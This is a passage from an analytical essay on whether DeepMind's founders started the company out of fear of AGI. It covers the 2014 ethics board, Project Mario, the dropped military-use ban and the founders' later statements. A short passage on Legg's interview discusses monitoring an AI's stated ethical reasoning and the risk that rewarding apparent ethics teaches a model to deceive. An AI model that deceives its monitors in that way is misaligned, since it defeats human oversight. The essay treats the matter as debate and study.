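The sale and the ethics board became public together on 26 January 2014, when the technology news site The Information published *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014). Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* added that Google reportedly had to agree to the board as a condition of the deal. The magazine's writer did not know what such a board would do.

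These reports are important because their date shows that the founders asked for an ethics board when they had very little public reputation to protect and most of the press found the idea odd. Whatever they meant by it, they did not invent it later to improve the story of how the company began.

Five years later, Hodson reported that the board had a legal basis. A person familiar with the deal told him that the two companies had signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior barristers in London, in the year before the acquisition. The agreement gave the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might be created. The same person insisted that the agreement was not a cosmetic concession and that it gave DeepMind solid legal grounds for keeping control. Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board.

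The third term was about military use. Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026, quotes Hassabis in the newsletter Transformer as saying that, under the acquisition agreement, "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes."

The evidence for these terms varies in quality:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Google and DeepMind set up an ethics board | Hassabis, on the record, in January 2016 |
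| The board was a condition of the sale | Press reports at the time of the sale |
| A signed contract gave the board control of any AGI | One unnamed source, in Hodson |
| All three founders sat on the board | Another unnamed source, in Hodson |
| The sale agreement ruled out military and intelligence use | Hassabis, as Turner quotes him |

The public has never seen the contract, so the strongest claim about it, that a board could legally stop Google from controlling AGI, rests on one anonymous person's account. That person may well have been on DeepMind's side of the deal and had a reason to make the agreement sound strong, since by 2019 people inside and outside the company were asking how long its independence would last.

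Google may have accepted such a term because it would cost nothing unless DeepMind succeeded. To use invented figures, if losing control of an AGI would cost Google $100bn, and its executives thought DeepMind had one chance in a thousand of building one, the term had an expected cost of $100m. If they later put the chance at one in ten, the expected cost rose to $10bn. A company could therefore sign such a promise cheaply in 2014 and regret it as AI improved.

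The founders, by contrast, expected to build AGI, so a right to control it was valuable to them in 2014. The Ethics Board is therefore good evidence that they took that aim seriously, but weaker evidence that they were afraid of AGI.

### One meeting at SpaceX

By later accounts, the Ethics Board met only once, in August 2015, at Musk's company SpaceX. That December, Musk helped launch OpenAI, which set out to build AGI in competition with DeepMind. His part in both shows how hard it was to find suitable overseers. Almost anyone outside Google who understood AGI well enough to supervise DeepMind, and cared enough to try, might also decide to build a rival.

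In January 2016, a Guardian reporter asked Hassabis whether DeepMind would publish any information about the ethics board. "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well," he replied, adding that the board was internal and discussed confidential matters. In the three years after the sale, the newspaper asked Google and DeepMind about the board several times, and this was the only answer it received on the record. In that time, DeepMind never disclosed who the members were or what they discussed.

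If the meeting at SpaceX was the board's only one, Hassabis's description of the board as "progressing very well" was too favorable. But he may have meant a different body. The meeting at Musk's company sounds like a gathering of outside advisers, whereas Hassabis described an internal board, and Hodson's source said the three founders were on it. There may have been one board whose membership changed, or a formal board under the contract and a looser group that met at SpaceX. In either case, nobody outside could check whether the board was doing anything, so it could reassure only people who already trusted DeepMind.

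### Project Mario

From 2015, the founders tried to replace the board with something stronger. That August, Google announced that it would reorganise under a new parent company, Alphabet, with some of its ventures as separate companies. This gave DeepMind a chance to ask for more independence. The talks, which DeepMind called Project Mario, remained secret for years. No contract or minutes from them are public even now, and the details come mainly from what people involved later recalled.

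Under one plan, DeepMind would have had a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independent. If the board decided by simple majority, either company's members would have needed the votes of two independents to outvote the other's. Alphabet, as DeepMind's only shareholder, could otherwise overrule the founders whenever it liked, so it would have given up a great deal of power. The plan would also have limited the founders. If all three independents and Alphabet's members had thought a system too dangerous to release, the founders would have lost by six votes to three.

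The founders also proposed to turn DeepMind into a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form common among charities and clubs. Such a company has no shares, so nobody can take it over by buying its stock. Its members promise to pay a small fixed sum, often £1, if it fails, and they usually get a say in how it is run but no share in profits. The founders believed that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build, according to a Wall Street Journal report based on people familiar with the plans and quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021).

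Independence would have been expensive. The founders set a target of $5bn in funding, of which Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, pledged $1bn. According to Hodson, DeepMind's accounts showed a loss of £282m in 2017, even after it charged other Alphabet companies £54m for its services. Without that income it would have lost £336m, or roughly $440m at the exchange rate of the time. Hoffman's pledge would have covered losses on that scale for a little over two years, and the full $5bn for more than eleven. The money would have run out much sooner, though, because the cost of computing for AI research was rising fast and DeepMind would have had to pay for computers that Google already owned.

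Google resisted the plan. It had bought DeepMind and was covering its losses, and the plan would have required it to keep working closely with a laboratory it could no longer direct. Google also had more to lose as AI became more important to its products. Larry Page, whom Hodson describes as the closest thing Hassabis had to a boss, sympathised with the founders. But Page stopped running Alphabet in December 2019, and Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, took over.

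In the meantime, Google had moved to take over a part of DeepMind that no special agreement protected. In November 2018 it created a division called Google Health, and within days it announced that the division would absorb DeepMind Health, which Suleyman had led. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that nobody would ever link patients' data to Google's accounts, products or services, and many people saw the takeover as a breach of that promise. DeepMind said that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent.

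The talks ended in April 2021. Hassabis told the staff on a video call that the effort to win more autonomy was over, and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and how people used it. The founders accepted this board six years after asking for one on which Google would be outnumbered two to one.

Google gained more control afterwards. After the 2023 merger, Hassabis ran the combined unit until August 2026, when he became its chairman. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), he told staff that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he was handing over day-to-day operations to concentrate on the big picture. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over running the unit, reports to Pichai, Google's chief executive. Google's chief executive therefore oversaw the unit building AGI in the period the Review Agreement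 was meant for, when AGI was near.

### What happened to the ban on military use

The ban on military use lasted longer than the Ethics Board, at least in public. In 2018, Google's staff protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and Google then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. DeepMind also signed a public pledge that year not to help develop or use lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

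But Google was selling cloud services to armed forces. GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* (2024) reports that about 200 DeepMind staff, roughly 5% of the workforce, signed a letter in May 2024 asking the company to drop its military contracts. In February 2025, Google removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its principles. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) reports that Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which gave global competition for leadership in AI as a reason.

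Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, reminded Hassabis of the 2014 contract and asked whether he had compromised for the chance to build AGI. Hassabis did not dispute that the contract existed. He said he didn't think he had compromised, because the world had become more dangerous, democratic values could no longer be taken for granted, and AI had become so widely available that anyone could use it. "Nothing's changed about our principles," he added, which he described as requiring that benefits substantially outweigh harms.

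This is a different kind of principle from the one Turner quotes. The sale agreement apparently ruled out all military use, whereas a rule about weighing benefits and harms permits it whenever someone judges the benefits large enough. Hassabis may always have seen the ban as one application of the broader rule, but someone who joined DeepMind because of the ban would have reason to think the principle had changed.

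In late April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models for classified work. A Google spokesperson confirmed the amended contract to Bloomberg and said it gave the Pentagon access to commercial models without custom development, according to Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times, *Google allows Pentagon to use its AI in classified military work*. On 1 May, a press release from the US Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, listed Google among eight companies that would deploy AI on the department's classified networks. According to its *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the systems were for "lawful operational use" and would support the military's decisions in every domain of warfare.

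The terms of Google's AI deal with the Pentagon are known mainly from a report in The Information, which relied on a person familiar with the deal. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* summarises them. The Pentagon may use Google's models for any lawful government purpose. The contract includes a statement that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, argues that such wording expresses a preference and does not bind the Pentagon. The contract gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions, and Google agreed to adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

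Hundreds of Google employees, many of them from DeepMind, had signed a letter against any classified work. Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reports that Google didn't tell its staff when it signed the deal, and that many learned of it from news stories shared in group chats. One DeepMind researcher said senior managers had repeatedly urged employees to trust the leadership. Turner resigned over the deal. Another engineer, Sofia Liguori, resigned later in the year. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) stresses that she left because of existing military contracts, not speculative fears of an AI apocalypse.

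Her distinction also applies to the founders. Military use is a form of misuse, and a founder could care a great deal about misuse but hardly at all about AGI risk. The 2014 ban shows that the founders had moral limits on what they would sell, which fits the social-purpose account at least as well as the safety-first account. For the same reason, what later happened to the ban is weak evidence of how much anyone feared AGI in 2010.

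It shows that the terms of the sale could achieve little once Google wanted something else. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, a rival AI company, lost its place in a Pentagon deal because it insisted on guarantees against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its leaders could refuse to give way because they controlled the company, whereas DeepMind's founders had sold theirs. Hassabis could at most have objected, resigned or tried to enforce the old agreement. He helped to announce the change in 2025, which suggests that he either agreed with it or thought his influence over AGI mattered more than a public fight over weapons.

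### Oversight or independence

The best evidence for the safety-first account in anything DeepMind did is that its founders bargained for oversight of a machine that didn't exist yet. In the 2014 sale they asked for an ethics board, which no law required, when they could have asked for a higher price, a bigger research budget or a guarantee of their jobs. After the board failed, they kept negotiating until 2021. People rarely keep up a pretence for that long in private talks that bring them no publicity.

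A sceptic could answer that all of these terms also protected the founders from Google. Hodson describes the 2014 arrangement as a way to stop Google from taking sole control of DeepMind's intellectual property. He treats it as one of several ways Hassabis kept his independence, along with his staff's loyalty and good publicity. If all three founders sat on the Ethics Board, they were to some extent overseeing themselves. It is also unclear whether they gave up anything to get these terms. Their concern about safety would be much harder to doubt if they had refused a higher offer from Google for a sale without conditions, but there is no good evidence that Google made one.

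To separate the two motives, we can look for terms that would have restrained the founders as well as Google. The board of nine is the best example, since its independent members could have sided with Alphabet against DeepMind. The company limited by guarantee is another, because it would have prevented the founders from ever selling the company again. A founder who wanted only freedom from Google would have preferred to buy the company back. Both proposals fit a sincere belief that nobody, including the founders, should control AGI alone. But how far the board restrained the founders would have depended on who chose the independent members, and the founders probably expected those members to be friendly.

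Suleyman's record with a smaller oversight body is less flattering. When he set up DeepMind Health in 2016, he appointed an Independent Review Panel of prominent people from British health care and technology to oversee its work. One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was more window-dressing than real oversight. According to several people familiar with the matter, he had asked Suleyman for the powers of a non-executive director, and Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind told Hodson that it did not recall this. Julian Huppert, who chaired the panel, defended it as more radical than Bracken had expected, because its members had no duty of confidentiality and could disclose whatever they found.

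Bracken resigned while Project Mario was under way. If the story is accurate, Suleyman was refusing to give outsiders formal power over his own division while he and his partners were asking Google to give outsiders formal power over AGI. He might have replied that an app that alerts doctors when patients deteriorate needs less supervision than a superintelligence. Still, the episode supports the sceptic's suspicion that the founders liked oversight more when it restrained someone else.

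The founders' response to failure can also be read in two ways. They kept building after the Ethics Board came to nothing, and again after the talks ended in 2021, when they remained under a board that Google dominated. Hassabis has since put more weight on trust than on formal structures. Someone who believed that AGI could kill everyone, and that no single corporation should control it, might have been expected to leave or at least slow down.

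The founders might have stayed because of Legg's 2008 argument that what matters is the safety of the first powerful AGI. Google owned the technology and the computers, so the work would have continued without them, perhaps with less care. But by that argument, they should stay however bad the terms become, as long as the people who would take over seem worse. The same reasoning favored building AGI with Thiel's money, selling to Google, and staying after Google had refused nearly everything the founders asked for. A founder who cared only about being the one to build AGI would have made the same choices.

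The founders are not publicly known to have given up any progress towards AGI for the sake of safety, for example by holding back a promising line of research until Google agreed to independent oversight. Doing so would have been a clearer sign of how much safety mattered to them. They had the means to try this, since Google had bought DeepMind largely for its people, many of whom were more loyal to Hassabis than to Google. They spent years working on oversight and put some of Google's money into safety research, but they do not seem to have let either delay their work towards AGI.

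## What the founders have said since

The founders have explained their motives many times since the sale to Google, mostly after ChatGPT made AI a concern of governments in late 2022. Hassabis now talks about danger far more than he used to, though the reason he gives for building AGI has hardly changed. Legg was openly afraid of AGI before the company existed and has lately turned to other problems. Suleyman has worried mainly about who holds power over the technology.

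### Hassabis before ChatGPT

At the Council on Foreign Relations, Mallaby recounted an early conversation in which Hassabis raised the danger of AGI with Musk. The two men met because Thiel had funded them both. Musk said his project was the most important in science because people could go to Mars if anything went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that if his AI wanted to follow Musk to Mars, it would build its own rocket. After a long silence, Musk decided he wanted to work on AI too. Mallaby gives no date, but the exchange must have taken place between Thiel's investment in 2010 and Musk's attempt to buy DeepMind in early 2014.

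If the story is accurate, Hassabis was talking about AGI risk in private while his public talks were about method. That counts against the account that the founders only later framed DeepMind around risk. But he was also answering a boast with a bigger one, because a machine that nobody can escape is a more important project than a rocket, and he could have said this without being very worried.

In January 2015 all three founders signed an open letter calling for research to keep AI robust and beneficial. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of technology. It was mild and many mainstream researchers signed it, so the founders risked little by signing.

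Hassabis was blunter in November 2022, a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT and before the public had taken much interest in AGI. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," he told Perrigo. He compared some people in his field to experimentalists who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material."

Still, the warning that everyone should go slowly suited both DeepMind and its owner, Google. DeepMind thought it was well ahead, and by Mallaby's account it did not worry much about competitors until ChatGPT appeared. Google had working chatbots in 2022 but held them back, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview on a technology show. Google feared that the chatbots' false statements would damage its reputation for reliable information.

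### More about danger, the same reason for building AGI

In May 2023 Hassabis and Legg signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In February 2025, the month Google dropped its promise about weapons, Hassabis told Axios (2025) that the more AI development turns into a race, the harder it becomes to keep AI safe.

Perrigo interviewed Hassabis again that year and asked for the worst case. Hassabis named two worries, misuse of AI by criminals or rogue states and "AGI risk itself", by which he meant losing control of systems that act on their own and improve themselves. He would not say whether this was likely. Winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, disagreed about it, and he concluded that nobody yet knew enough to quantify the risk. Some things had turned out easier than the pessimists expected, but he still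 thought the risk was significant and wanted researchers to deal with it in advance.

Later in the same interview, Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he was a scientist or a technologist. Hassabis called himself a "scientist first and foremost" and said that everything he had done was in pursuit of knowledge. He said he was an entrepreneur second, mostly because that was the fastest way to do things. He did not give the risk from AGI as his motive, although it had become one of his main subjects.

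He came closer to doing so in April 2026. *Forget the chatbot wars* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that he told an audience in London he had a "gnawing feeling" that "getting AGI safely over the line for humanity" mattered much more than the commercial race. He was talking about what matters now that AGI seems near. The following month, at Stanford, he still gave science and medicine as his original purpose.

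In the Stanford conversation, which McDowell (2026) transcribes, a student asked Hassabis how he thought about the effects of AGI on society. He replied that he thought about them all the time and had done so "from the beginning because we were planning for success". The rest of his answer assumes that people "get the technology right" and asks what kind of economy could work without scarcity and where people would find meaning. He was claiming to have thought ahead about the results of success. He did not mention extinction in this answer, although his remark about planning could easily be mistaken for a claim that the founders planned for catastrophe in 2010.

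Even that claim is doubtful. When Perrigo asked him in 2025 how the wealth from AGI would reach people without jobs, Hassabis answered, "I haven't spent a lot of my time personally on this". Perrigo's question was narrower than the student's, but the distribution of wealth is a large part of how AGI would affect society.

Hassabis also told the Stanford audience that ten to fifteen years earlier he had been "very worried" about a race, which he expected once other technology leaders saw how important AGI would be. The safety-first account depends on a similar expectation, because it assumes that others would build AGI anyway. But DeepMind had already been founded by 2011, fifteen years before the talk, and Hassabis did not say that he started it to get ahead of such a race.

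Hassabis said that if he had a magic wand, he would have built AGI in a research institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory, where the best minds could criticise one another's work and test every step. AGI might then have taken ten years longer to arrive, but specialised systems like AlphaFold would have cured diseases in the meantime. Instead, he took venture capital and sold the company to Google, and by his own account he became an entrepreneur to move faster. He may have wanted to go fast while AGI was remote and slow down once it was close, which is roughly the order of work Legg proposed in 2009.

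Hassabis used a different comparison with his biographer, Mallaby, who asked what DeepMind's first office had been like. Hassabis said it was perfect, because the physicist Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction at the pedestrian crossing outside. "We are the new Manhattan Project," he added, in Mallaby's retelling. Many Manhattan Project scientists joined because they feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first, so the comparison could express the whole safety-first argument or just the size of his ambition. In passages quoted in *Book review*, he imagines a few elite scientists in a secluded research centre, an idea that occasionally came up in conversation.

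CERN and the Manhattan Project are nearly opposite models for keeping AGI safe. CERN shares its results among many countries, while the Manhattan Project was a secret weapons programme under an American general. Hassabis evidently liked the idea of a single project run by the best people, but he is less likely to have decided by 2010 who would supervise it.

Hassabis's harshest judgement of himself is known only indirectly. According to TBPN Digest, Mallaby said Hassabis told him that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI but failing as a steward of it, so the exact words may not be Hassabis's. The same page attributes the failure to the AI race, which now includes China and makes it hard for any laboratory to slow down alone.

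People rarely invent an admission of failure to improve their reputation, so the remark is good evidence that Hassabis now thinks stewardship was part of his job, though not of when he took that job on. The admission is also milder than it seems, because he shares the blame for the failure with every competitor but gets full credit for the success.

### Legg on capabilities and safety

In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an interview apparently from the autumn of 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that Legg had gone into DeepMind to speed up safety research. Patel then asked whether the company had done more for safety or for capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. "I don't know," said Legg. "It's hard to judge, actually."

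Legg recalled that he had worried about AGI long before DeepMind but had found it very hard to hire anyone to work on safety. The first recruit, who came "back in 2013 or so", had already published on AGI safety but agreed to work on it only part-time because he feared that giving up capabilities research would damage his career. A moment later, Legg said that DeepMind "always had an AGI safety group".

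The two statements can't both be right, unless Legg counted himself as a group. The memory of the reluctant recruit is more believable because it is specific and doesn't make the company look especially good. If the date is right, DeepMind was paying for some safety work before Google bought it, around the time the Atari program began to succeed. In his 2009 plan, Legg had called for more attention to safety at that stage. The recruit's fear for his career also helps explain why the company published nothing on the subject for years.

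Legg admitted that "we have accelerated capabilities" but played down the effect. He noted that ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that drew investors to the field, did not come from DeepMind. He said AlphaGo had changed some people's minds and DeepMind could take on larger projects than most universities. But the research community was much bigger than one company, and scientists about to publish an idea often found that somebody else had just had it. "Maybe we've sped things up a bit," he said, but he thought much of the progress would have happened before long anyway.

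The same argument could apply to safety. If good ideas emerge when the time is right, other people would soon have studied AGI safety too, and DeepMind deserves less credit for making the subject respectable. Legg could answer that in 2010 thousands of researchers were trying to make programs more capable, while hardly anyone studied how to control AGI, so one more group made a bigger difference to safety. His trouble hiring supports this answer.

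The danger depends on the gap between the arrival of AGI and the arrival of methods to control it. Suppose, with invented dates, that without DeepMind AGI would come in 2035 and the methods in 2040, leaving five dangerous years. If DeepMind brings AGI forward to 2030 and the methods to 2032, the gap shrinks to two years. If AGI comes in 2030 but the methods come only in 2039, the gap grows to nine. Nobody knows the real dates, so Legg's "I don't know" is reasonable. But in 2008 he had argued that a careful group should try to build AGI first because this would improve humanity's chances, and after thirteen years of trying he could not say whether it had.

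He told TIME in 2023 that making AGI safe "may not be as hard as we think", partly because researchers had since dealt with difficulties that early writers foresaw, such as getting a machine to understand human values. He told Patel that trying to contain a very capable system would probably fail, so its makers had to give it good values. He proposed that the system reason step by step before acting about what each option would lead to and whether it was ethical, and that people check that reasoning.

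Patel objected that people usually worry about a machine's aims, since it could understand ethics perfectly well and still pursue something else. He added that rewarding it for seeming ethical might teach it to deceive. Legg agreed that such rewards had dangerous aspects. He proposed questioning the system at length about ethics and continuing to monitor its decisions. This only works if the reasoning people can see is what drives the machine, a condition he acknowledged two years later in Google DeepMind: The Podcast's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025).

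In that episode he told the mathematician Hannah Fry that his main focus was now what happens if AGI arrives and is reasonably safe. He wanted to know how a society would share wealth when machines did most of the thinking, and whether such machines might be conscious. He still worked on safety, partly because he doubted anyone could stop the development of superintelligence while countries and companies were competing over it.

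Legg spoke most starkly about extinction in 2009 and 2011, when such talk could only make him look odd, and he has sounded calmer since it became respectable. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the concern about risk were a later framing. He may have become more hopeful, but as a senior Google employee speaking on Google's own podcast, he also has other reasons to sound calm.

### Suleyman on power

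Suleyman eventually left Google and became head of AI at Microsoft. *The Coming Wave*, his 2023 book with Michael Bhaskar, is about "containment", which means keeping AI and synthetic biology under human control as both become cheap and spread. He fears that small groups will use them to cause disasters, and that governments will build oppressive surveillance systems to prevent those disasters.

He also expects economic damage. *Book review* mentions his concern that "a jobs recession will crater tax receipts". Governments would lose income from wage taxes just when many more people needed their help. The reviewer at first dismissed this concern but later decided it was reasonable.

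Suleyman's idea of safety is thus largely about power and livelihoods. An AGI that did exactly what Google wanted would be safe in the sense Legg usually meant, but for Suleyman it could still be a disaster if Google used it to enrich a few people and put everyone else out of work. According to *Book review*, he was the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board. Such a board restrains the AGI's owner, so it addresses his worry much better than it addresses the risk of an AGI that no longer obeys anyone.

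This helps explain how the founders could all sincerely want safety without all fearing the same thing. Suleyman's book appeared thirteen years after the founding, so it cannot show what he thought in 2010. But his helpline for young Muslims and his human rights work came before DeepMind, so he probably cared about injustice from the start. There is no comparable evidence from that time that he feared a machine getting out of control.

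### The lecture of 2009

Mallaby says that Hassabis and Legg bonded in 2009 at a lecture in which Legg warned that machines might subjugate or destroy humanity. TBPN Digest says they first met at "an AI safety lecture". If either version is right, the partnership behind DeepMind began with a warning about AGI. TIME's profile of Legg doesn't mention a lecture and says he met Hassabis as a fellow researcher at UCL.

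The obvious candidate is Legg's talk at Birkbeck on 31 October 2009. The year and speaker match, and Legg ended with a nightmare scenario. Birkbeck is a short walk from UCL's main buildings, and admission was free.

Other details fit less well. The advance notice described Legg's talk as a "state-of-the-art review" of how superintelligent machines might work, and listed whether it would be wise to build one last among seven topics. According to Wood, the danger on the final slide was that the results might be completely unpredictable, which is vaguer than subjugation or destruction. Wood does not mention Hassabis, but he had little reason to pick out a neuroscientist in an audience of fifty.

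The dates may also conflict. In Hodson's account, Hassabis spent a year seeking an invitation to the Singularity Summit of August 2010, and another account of Mallaby's book credits Legg with bringing him there. If both accounts are exact, the two men knew each other by August 2009, more than two months before Halloween. But people often say "a year" when they mean ten months, and Hassabis may have begun trying before he met Legg.

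The accounts are easiest to reconcile if Hassabis and Legg first met at UCL and a lecture by Legg then brought them closer. It could have been the one at Birkbeck or another with no public record, perhaps inside the university. Mallaby probably got the story from Hassabis, though he also spoke to about a hundred other people. A clear recollection from Legg would help, since he gave the lecture. The videos of the Birkbeck talk that Wood mentions might also help, if they show Hassabis asking a question.

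If Hassabis attended the lecture, he would have heard about MC-AIXI, the program that taught itself simple games, before he heard the warning. Its makers were then teaching it draughts and planned to teach it chess next. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and had designed computer games, so he would have wanted to talk to Legg even without the warning on the last slide. His attendance could prove that he knew of the danger before he founded DeepMind, but he may have approached Legg because of the games.

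### How far to believe them

The founders agree that they meant to build AGI and that DeepMind took the dangers seriously early on. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent witnesses, because they worked together for years and had time to settle on a common story. Each also tends to describe the part in which he matters most. Hassabis recalls a plan of more than thirty years and a race that he saw coming. Legg recalls worrying about AGI when others thought the subject absurd, and presents DeepMind as the first AGI company. Suleyman is known mainly for his part in the struggle for oversight.

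Hassabis has had the most to gain from a long record of concern, because governments are more likely to take advice from the head of a leading laboratory if they believe he was worried long before they were. In May 2026, while the American government was considering an order to require tests of new models before release, he told Axios that safety "needs to be accelerated" (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026). At Stanford he asked for light and adaptable regulation, probably informed by the leading laboratories. He also made remarks there that did not serve this interest, saying that the public was right to be concerned and that some of his peers might have ulterior motives for their predictions, such as raising money.

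Dated evidence is a better test than anyone's apparent sincerity, and it supports some of the founders' claims much better than others:

| Later claim | Who made it | Dated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| He worried about AGI before DeepMind | Legg, to Patel | His thesis and online comments of 2008, and the talk of 2009 |
| He has expected an even chance of AGI by 2028 for more than two decades | Legg, to TIME | The same forecast in 2011, but nothing from around 2001 |
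| DeepMind hired its first safety researcher in about 2013 | Legg, to Patel | None from that year; safety papers from 2016 |
| The plan was to build AGI | Hassabis, in McDowell | His interview of August 2010 |
| AGI was to serve science and medicine | Hassabis, in McDowell | His talk of 2015 on physics, but nothing from 2010 |
| He thought about the effects on society from the beginning | Hassabis, in McDowell | The ethics board of 2014, but nothing earlier |
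| He feared a race 10 to 15 years ago | Hassabis, in McDowell | None from him; Legg warned of an arms race in 2011 |

Legg's claim about his own early worry is the best supported of these. Hassabis's aim of building AGI is equally well documented, but the evidence that he foresaw its effects is mostly his own word, and he could have got the fear of a race from Legg at any time after 2009. The business plan that the founders showed investors in 2010 would be better evidence than another interview. Hassabis remembers its two steps, but nobody seems to have published it, so outsiders cannot check whether it also mentioned danger.

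## How biographers, rivals and critics explain the founding

Most people who want to know why the founders started DeepMind don't have their business plan, so they rely on one long magazine article and four books. The authors had very different access to the founders, which affected their explanations.

### Five histories

Hodson, writing in 2019, had the least help. Hassabis would not talk to him, and most of his 25 sources stayed anonymous. He writes mainly about the struggle between Hassabis and Google over control of AGI, and says little about motives. He says Hassabis took up neuroscience because understanding the brain was the last thing he lacked for his quest, which fits the science-first account. He also says Hassabis saw the sale to Google as a way to hasten AGI and "solve the causes of human misery", which fits the social-purpose account. He calls Legg "AGI-obsessed" but does not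 mention that Legg feared AGI. His best evidence for the safety-first account is the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which he treats mainly as a defence against Google.

Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter, drew on hundreds of interviews for *Genius Makers* (2021), many from his earlier reporting. DeepMind is one of several stories in the book, which is about the researchers who revived neural networks and the companies that competed to hire them. Metz presents the founders as people who believed in AGI when hardly anyone else did, and he treats Legg's worry as part of that belief. He doesn't choose between the science-first and safety-first accounts, and his book gives some support to both.

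Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2021 that Project Mario, DeepMind's attempt to win independence from Google, had failed. Her book *Supremacy* (2024) is about the rivalry between Hassabis and Sam Altman of OpenAI. According to the podcast Keen On America, she sees it as a contest of personal style as much as of corporate power. Shortform's *PDF Summary* of the book adds that she examines the ethical problems that arose as powerful technology companies gained control. In her account, the founders began with ideals, scientific for Hassabis and social for Suleyman, which large companies then eroded. This is nearly the opposite of the later-framing account, in which the high-minded talk came afterwards.

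Keach Hagey wrote *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, after more than 250 interviews, including some with Altman. The book covers DeepMind mainly as background to OpenAI. Of the five authors, Hagey ties DeepMind's origins most closely to the people who feared AGI, because she credits Yudkowsky with inspiring Legg and introducing the founders to Thiel. But her evidence concerns Legg and the introduction, and her best sources knew Altman's circle better than they knew DeepMind's small London office.

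Mallaby had by far the best access to Hassabis for *The Infinity Machine* (2026). The Wire, an Indian news site, reports that he talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours over three years and interviewed more than a hundred other people. Datta, in *The deep mind of Demis Hassabis*, reports hundreds of hours, but he includes time spent with Hassabis's associates.

| History | Access | Main subject | Account it supports most |
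|---|---|---|---|
| Hodson, 2019 | 25 sources, most of them anonymous, but not Hassabis | Who controls DeepMind's AGI | Science-first and social-purpose |
| Metz, 2021 | Hundreds of people across the field | The revival of neural networks | Science-first, with Legg's worry |
| Olson, 2024 | People familiar with the talks with Google | Hassabis against Altman | Science-first and social-purpose |
| Hagey, 2025 | Altman and more than 250 interviews | Altman's career | Safety-first, through Legg |
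| Mallaby, 2026 | Hassabis, for over thirty hours, and many others | Hassabis and his quest | Science-first, with safety present from the start |

People who had worked under Hassabis could tell Hodson about contracts, losses and quarrels, but few of them could know why he wanted AGI in 2010. Hassabis could explain his motives to Mallaby, but he has the largest stake in how they are described.

### Mallaby's claim about safety

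Mallaby has claimed that concern with safety was "baked into DeepMind even before its founding". This fits his science-first account, since founders driven by curiosity can also know that AGI is dangerous.

There is a good case for the claim. Legg had described the danger in his thesis and argued about it with Yudkowsky two years before the founding. If Mallaby is right that Hassabis and Legg bonded over a lecture on that danger, Hassabis knew what his partner believed before they had a company. Hassabis soon warned Musk that an AI could follow him to Mars. Mallaby also told interviewers in TBPN Digest that safety was a formal condition of the sale to Google.

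Hassabis also thought that a single leading project, or "singleton", was the safest way to build AGI, according to a passage from Mallaby quoted in the LessWrong *Book review*. No competitor could force such a project to hurry. When Musk helped launch OpenAI in 2015, a few months after attending DeepMind's safety meeting, Hassabis felt that Musk had double-crossed him. His anger suggests that he cared who built AGI, not only whether it was built, though a founder who simply wanted to be first would have been just as angry.

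Legg's writings and the lecture are the only evidence in this case from before the founding. The writings express only Legg's views, and the account of the lecture relies on memory. It is fair to say that concern about AGI risk was "baked in" to the company, because one of its three founders brought it with him. It is much less certain that Hassabis shared that concern at the time.

Other material in the book suggests different motives. In the introduction, quoted by Hindustan Times, Hassabis says that understanding the mystery of the universe is "my religion, kind of". His choice of a buyer also fits the science-first account. According to the LessWrong reviewer, Facebook offered more for DeepMind than Google did, but Hassabis rejected Mark Zuckerberg because Zuckerberg didn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. He chose Google mainly because it could credibly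 promise enough computing power. Turning down the higher bid shows that he wasn't mainly after money, but on this account he judged the buyers by how seriously they took AI and how much computing power they had, not by how careful they would be.

Barrington, in *The Infinity Machine by Sebastian Mallaby (2026)*, finds a more social purpose in the same book. In his summary, which an AI drafted from his notes, DeepMind's founding premise was an "ingenuity gap". Problems such as steadying the financial system after 2008 and feeding a growing population were becoming too hard for people to solve without a machine's help. That premise doesn't mention danger, and it would have suited Suleyman at least as well as Hassabis.

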